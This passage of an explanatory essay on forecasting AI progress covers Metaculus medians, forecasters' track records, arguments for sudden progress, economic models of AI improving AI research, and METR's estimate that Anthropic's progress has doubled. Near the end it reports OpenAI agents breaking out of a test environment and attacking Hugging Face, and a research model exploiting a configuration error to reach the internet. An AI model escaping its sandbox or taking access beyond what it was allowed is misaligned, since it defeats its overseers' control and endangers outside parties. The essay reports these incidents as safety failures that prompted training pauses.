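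Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, a newsletter post about these changes, reports that Kokotajlo had given such an acceleration only about a 4% chance. Zvi argues that the companies' own accounts had already justified much of the change, so the forecasters were late to update. If he's right, they made the same mistake as the researchers in the surveys, despite updating every few months. In any case, a median that can move by three years after one report is a poor basis for a plan that depends on a particular year.

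### Dates that stay two years away

Metaculus is a website where volunteers make forecasts and can change them at any time. Its median date for "weakly general" AI was 2026 in early 2024 and August 2028 in July 2026, about two years away each time. Between the end of 2024 and July 2026, the median for a more demanding version moved from about 2031 to October 2032. Benchmark scores rose steeply in both periods.

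This may look like growing pessimism, but it can happen without any bad news. Suppose forecasters always give a 29% chance that the event will happen in the next year if it hasn't happened yet. The median wait $m$ satisfies

$$(1 - 0.29)^m = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

which makes $m$ about two years, no matter when anyone asks. The date therefore slips by a year every year until the event happens.

The forecasts also depend on the questions' exact criteria. To count as weakly general, a single system has to pass four tests, which include a particular kind of Turing test and learning an old Atari game from less than 100 hours of play. A model could be far more useful than the question's writers imagined and still not qualify, perhaps only because nobody has run the tests. The harder question also requires a robot to assemble a model car, so better scores in mathematics and coding do little to help a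 system meet its criteria.

### Too slow on scores, too fast on use?

The failed forecasts on MATH, the Olympiad and the prize problems, along with those on robotaxis and radiology, fit the idea that experts underestimate AI's test scores but overestimate its use. However, most of the robotaxi promises came from executives who needed investors, while the surveys went to academics with little to sell. The difference could therefore come from who made the forecasts rather than what they were forecasting.

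Epoch AI's sample is a fairer test because the same people answered questions about both benchmarks and effects. Their forecasts were too low on two of the five benchmarks, too high on one and almost exactly right on the other two. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. These two large errors were in opposite directions, so they don't support the pattern.

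Forecasts have predicted success too early for tasks that need physical machines, near-perfect reliability or somebody's permission, such as folding laundry, driving and reading medical scans, and too late for software that people can buy straight away. Revenue from such software has grown faster than forecast, which counts against the view that real-world effects always lag, although revenue measures what customers pay and not what they gain.

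Selective memory also distorts the record. People still quote Hinton's advice about radiologists because it was so wrong. Complete lists of predictions avoid this problem. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions each year and grades them the next. Of the 69 predictions it has published grades for, 33 were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. Its writers grade their own predictions, and they don't give probabilities, so the list can't show calibration. Still, the record is much better than the famous quotations would suggest.

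Successful forecasts can be chosen just as selectively. In a 2021 essay imagining the years up to 2026, Kokotajlo foresaw models reasoning step by step and training runs costing $100 million. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judges the essay largely correct and lists some misses, but its writer worked with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*. Many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and this essay is well known because it did well. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that expected human-level AI by 2027, is a better test because it was famous before anyone could check it. Of its eight main predictions, an outside reviewer's *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three as on track, four as undecided and one, that freely available models would fade away, as clearly wrong.

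### Extending the line or asking an expert

Chess is the classic success for simple extrapolation. In their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best programs since 1965 and extended the line, which reached the world champion's level in 1997. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov that year. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, call this an exception among early forecasts, most of which did badly. They suggest that chess was easier to forecast because it has a rating that everyone accepts, while "human-level intelligence" has no scale on which to extrapolate.

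Forecasters often did worse when they had a trend and overruled it. Several of those whose Cybench forecasts were too low explained that the tasks looked hard, and did not extrapolate from earlier scores. AlQuraishi doubted that the recent trend in protein structure prediction would last, but AlphaFold 2 beat it. Grace and colleagues cite Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts, who did worse than crude extrapolation.

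But extending a trend can also produce a forecast that is too low. Many people in Epoch AI's sample forecast revenue by assuming that it would double or triple in a year. Part of their error came from the survey, which gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would still have given too low a forecast, $19.2 billion, because revenue grew 4.8-fold. The MATH benchmark had hardly any trend to extend, because it was new and the best score was close to zero.

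METR's time horizon grew faster than its old seven-month doubling time implied. Kokotajlo and Lifland had started from the same data but judged that growth would speed up, which proved more accurate than extending the old trend. By early 2026 the horizon at an 80% success rate was growing at 1.04 times the pace of their central projection. However, the chart they originally published contained an error, and progress ran at only 0.66 times the pace of that curve.

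Extrapolation is therefore a good starting point for broad measures with a long record, but it fails when the slope changes, as the slope of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index did in 2024. Forecasters need more than past scores to anticipate the next change.

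## What could cause a sharper break than any so far?

Forecasts that extend a trend fail when its slope changes, and some researchers expect the slope of AI progress to change far more than it did in 2024. Their proposed causes range from a single missing idea to AI systems that take over AI research. Most of the measurable evidence concerns AI research, and by late 2026 it suggested that one company was progressing about twice as fast as before, but not that progress would keep accelerating by itself.

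### Sudden arrival and explosive growth

Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, separates two claims that people often treat as one. The first is that human-level AI will arrive suddenly, with little warning from earlier systems. The second is that progress will become explosive after it arrives. Either could be true without the other. AI could approach human level gradually over 20 years and then improve a thousandfold in a single year. Or a laboratory could unexpectedly build a human-level system and need another decade to make the next improvement.

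Most arguments for a break support only one of these claims. Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, explained that she was collecting the arguments because the debate had changed so few minds. She found none of them very compelling so far, but so many people who had thought about it disagreed that she suspected she was missing something. The table condenses six arguments from the resulting list, AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.)

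| Premises | Conclusion | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Human brains differ little from those of other apes, but people achieve far more | A small step near human level will bring a huge gain | Evolution was not selecting for science or engineering, and much of human success may come from shared knowledge |
| Larger brains seem far more capable, and developers can always add chips | More hardware will produce a leap | If hardware paid off that well, developers would already be using a great deal of it |
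| Intelligence depends on one simple, valuable idea | Whoever finds it will leap ahead | People have invented many simple things, and large jumps are still rare |
| Copying a finished system is cheap | One human-level system will quickly become a huge number | The copies replace copies of a slightly worse program, as with a new audio player |
| Replacing a person takes many skills, which improve unevenly | The first full replacement will far surpass people at some of them | Companies can usually combine a partly capable machine with a person first |
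| Better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI | Progress will explode | Feedback loops are common and rarely grow fast enough to dominate |

The argument from uneven skills has held up better than the others. AI Impacts gave the example of self-driving cars, which might be far better than people at noticing bicycles by the time they were safe enough to drive alone. Waymo's cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers from early on. But this kind of jump is limited to particular skills, and engineers can anticipate it.

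Most of the replies rely on the low base rate of jumps in other technologies. That is a sensible starting point, but it can't settle whether AI is an exception.

### One missing idea, or many competing teams

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued in 2008 that AI is probably an exception. He thought general intelligence might work properly only once its last component is in place, so a program could look unimpressive until someone adds that component and then suddenly become far more powerful. A nuclear chain reaction has a similar threshold, dying out below a critical mass and exploding above it. He saw a hint of such a threshold in the gap in intelligence between people and chimpanzees, which share about 95% of their DNA.

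Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, expects competition to make progress more gradual. A slightly better system is worth money, so many teams look for small improvements, and a design that lacks one part usually still works somewhat. He therefore expects someone to build and sell a weaker version before anyone builds the full one. He thinks AI that could make the world economy grow by 50% a year would come before AI that could double it in a year, probably by years rather than months.

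Christiano and Yudkowsky both expect extremely fast progress once AI reaches human level, but they disagree about how suddenly it will get there. Christiano expects gradual progress but allows for exceptions. The Wright brothers made several breakthroughs in quick succession, partly because so few people were working on flight. Nuclear weapons came suddenly despite an enormous effort, because a chain reaction either sustains itself or dies out. AI is no longer a neglected field, so Yudkowsky's argument depends on intelligence having a similar threshold.

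Language models are evidence against that. GPT-3 could do a little of many things, and its successors can do more of them. The nearest thing to a new insight since then is training models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to these reasoning models. The idea made the trend steeper, as Christiano would expect, but did not put one company years ahead of the rest. This is only one case, though, and there may be simple, powerful ideas that nobody has tried. Researchers couldn't tell from their progress charts that they had missed one.

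After a long debate in 2021, Christiano gave an AI about an 8% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. The gold-medal scores of July 2025 favour Yudkowsky by about two to one. That is weak evidence, and a forecast about one contest is little help in judging whether the last component of intelligence is still missing.

### When agents can repair their own mistakes

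Reliability could also create a threshold. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes a common expectation that an agent that can plan and correct errors well enough for a task of several weeks should also manage one of several months, because the longer task mostly needs more of the same skills.

Suppose an agent makes $f$ serious mistakes an hour and catches and repairs a share $c$ of them. If the mistakes come at random and any unrepaired one ruins the task, the length of task it completes half the time is

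$$h = \frac{\ln 2}{f\,(1-c)}$$

If an agent makes one mistake every ten hours and repairs none, its horizon is about 7 hours. If it repairs half its mistakes, the horizon is 14 hours. Repairing 90% raises it to 69 hours, and repairing 99% raises it to about 690 hours, or 17 working weeks. Going from 90% to 99% adds about ten times as many hours as going from zero to 90%.

This mechanism is real, but there are reasons to expect a smaller jump from it. The mistakes an agent fails to notice are probably the hardest kind to fix, so going from 90% to 99% could take much longer than going from 0% to 90%. Horizons also already double about every four months, so a tenfold increase, or 3.3 doublings, would put the trend ahead by only about 13 months even if it happened overnight. And as DeepMind points out, other technologies have thresholds too, yet rarely jump.

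### A simple model of AI improving AI

When AI Impacts compiled its list, it said the argument from feedback would become strong if quantitative models showed the loop to be fast and persistent. Economists have since built such models. Let $A$ be the level of AI software, measured by how little computing power it needs to reach a given ability, and let $R$ be research effort. A standard model of innovation gives

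$$\frac{dA}{dt} = R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

(with units chosen to avoid a constant). The exponent $\lambda$ says how much faster progress gets when effort rises, and it is below 1 if extra researchers get in each other's way. The exponent $\beta$ says how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. If AI does all the research, better software means proportionally more effort, so $R$ grows in step with $A$. The growth rate of the software is then

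$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{\lambda - \beta}$$

How the doubling time of $A$ changes depends on the ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$. If $r$ is above 1, the extra research effort outweighs the growing difficulty, so each doubling takes less time than the last, and if $r$ is below 1, each takes more. The table uses $\lambda = 1$ and an assumed 12 months for the first doubling.

| $r$ | First doubling | Second | Third | First five together |
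|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 months | 7.6 | 4.8 | 29 months |
| 1.25 | 12 months | 10.4 | 9.1 | 46 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 12 months | 14.3 | 17.0 | 87 months |

At $r = 1.25$ the doublings keep shrinking, and $A$ mathematically becomes infinite in less than eight years, though in practice some limit would stop this. The effect is small for the first few years. After five doublings the software is only 14 months ahead of steady growth. With $r = 3$, 13 doublings would take less than three years instead of 13. That would put the software ten years ahead of the old trend, a gain as large as a moderate discontinuity, although no single step would be a jump.

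Automating AI research is not enough to cause an explosion in AI capability. Burtsev (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, using a "reproduction number" like the one for epidemics. When it is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next generation of systems. A system can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can also be rapid when the number stays below that level.

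### Estimating the strength of the loop

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the best attempt to put numbers on this in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. On a path of steady growth, $r$ equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The estimates they collect for efficiency range from 1.5-fold a year to tenfold. The lowest figure is for small-scale training, and the same study gives 2.5-fold for the largest models. Staff numbers at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year and the total stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. If research effort has roughly tripled each year, $r$ is about 0.8 with 2.5-fold efficiency growth and about 2 with tenfold growth, so the historical data don't show which side of the threshold we are on.

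But the simple model assumes that research effort rises in proportion to the software, and so far people still do much of the work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask how much a gain in capability helps researchers. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate, from what is known about how much AI helps engineers, that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents arrived. They conclude that the feedback is not currently strong enough to sustain acceleration, but that it seems to be strengthening.

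The gap between 9% and 15% is larger than it looks because the gains compound. Over 15 points, about a year's progress on the index, gains of 9% a point multiply productivity by 3.6, while gains of 15% multiply it by 8. However, the 9% is a rough estimate based largely on reported productivity, and the researchers describe vast uncertainty in both the data and the model.

The loop could also accelerate for a while and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. AI may help most with parts of the work where a computer can check the result quickly, such as making a program run faster on a given chip. But a program that already uses the chip at 50% efficiency can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that AI could become much better at AI research without becoming much better at the tasks that matter to the rest of the economy.

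### Why experiments need chips

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest to experiments and unreleased models. If a thousand automated researchers had to share the same chips, they might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

To put this into the model, suppose that research effort depends equally on AI labour and on experimental computing power $E$:

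$$R = A^{1/2} E^{1/2}$$

If $E$ stays fixed, doubling the software now raises effort by only 41%, and the effective $r$ is half what it was. The optimistic case of 1.25 becomes 0.625, and successive doublings take 12, 14.8 and 18.2 months. Software would still improve if the supply of chips grew, but in the long run that supply would determine how fast. The limit is even stricter if nothing can replace experiments, just as speeding up half a job can't make the whole job more than twice as fast.

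Better researchers might get more out of each experiment, or learn from small experiments what now requires large ones. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far labour can substitute for experimental computing, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive. Data could also become a limit. Whether the overall effect is positive or negative depends on quantities that nobody outside the companies can measure well.

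### What the companies and outside tests report

Most figures on AI doing AI research come from the companies developing it. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, and that its contributors now merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. The amount of code is a poor measure of progress, as the small rise in finished software on GitHub showed.

Anthropic's other measure, the share of its AI R&D work that Claude "leads", is more relevant here. The share was 26% in August, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026), and had been below 1% in February. The company's own models made the ratings, and "leads" still means under human supervision. None of the work counted as fully autonomous, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026). Such a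 share can also jump, as benchmark scores do, when many tasks cross from "helps" to "leads" at about the same time.

OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that take a researcher a few days. A person still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. The writer Ramez Naam judged that OpenAI's scores on tasks from its real research were flat in 2026. If he is right, newer models have improved on public benchmarks without getting much better at the work a feedback loop would depend on.

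Two independent tests give different impressions. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers on AI. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, gave ordinary coding agents a topic or a whole field in optimisation theory and physical science, without suggesting any ideas, and told them not to stop. Within weeks the agents had produced more notes, draft papers and proofs than the two researchers could review in months. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked.

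The difference may come from the subject. Agents can do much of a theoretical paper by reasoning and check some of it by computer, but they have to test a new training method by running it. Judging which questions are worth asking may also matter more in AI research. But two rejected papers are a tiny sample, and Gusev and Bernal Neira have not yet checked how much of their agents' work is new.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

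The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had access to Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

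The estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before rests mainly on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, though METR's 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included every developer's models, it got 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

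This seems to conflict with Epoch AI's own index, which stayed close to its trend through September 2026. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics drives more of the recent movement in Epoch's. Anthropic's data also include models it has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Zvi concedes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace, but argues that the internal models rule this out.

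METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. Taken literally, that guess means Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help.

Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those using the most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If researchers are 12 times as productive but the models improve only twice as fast, either something else is holding progress back or the researchers are overestimating, and probably both. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of such a survey in May, partly because METR's own earlier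 research had found that people judge these effects badly.

The doubling is not evidence that the loop sustains itself, because AI could double the pace of research once and then raise it no further if harder problems offset each later improvement in the models. The test is whether the pace keeps rising while staff and computing power stay constant, and at Anthropic neither has stayed constant. A doubled pace is also modest by historical standards, since a year of it puts a company one year ahead of its old trend. METR did not see significant bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration, which is a reason to expect the figure to rise, but outsiders can't check the reasoning.

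They can't check much of the rest either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, says in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that details of what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster. That is a plausible reason, and the redactions also protect trade secrets before the company sells shares to the public. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's staff disagreed among themselves on some points.

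Anthropic's public position had been more cautious. In its August risk report, the company said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless as a measurement, but it matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets an early warning threshold at 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thinks they may already have crossed that threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic has crossed it.

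### Power, chips and the pauses of 2026

The supply of chips will probably slow AI progress before any law does. At 3.3-fold growth a year, the world would have 36 times as much AI computing power after three years. Even if chips did four times as much work per watt, data centres would need nine times as much electricity. Cunningham and colleagues note that electricity, capital or the growth of the wider economy may limit computing power, and that better algorithms have historically depended on more computing power.

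Developers have also been able to expand reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, faster than their total computing power, because it started as a small share of that power. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as the total. But a company whose models earn more can buy more chips, which raises the total. This second feedback loop is slower because data centres take time to build.

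In 2026 AI models' own behaviour slowed their development. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". OpenAI also wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer.

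In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, after tightening security and blocking internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that this pause lasted 11 days.

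OpenAI's two pauses total about 25 days, or 7% of a year, which is a small delay compared with a doubling of pace, and neither stopped all research. The pauses show that a company can stop its most important training at short notice to fix a specific failure. A longer slowdown would need competitors to agree, or governments to make them. Dario Amodei called for one in September. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump opposed it. Amodei published it a month into METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic. One of the unreleased models behind the speed-up finished training there in September or October.
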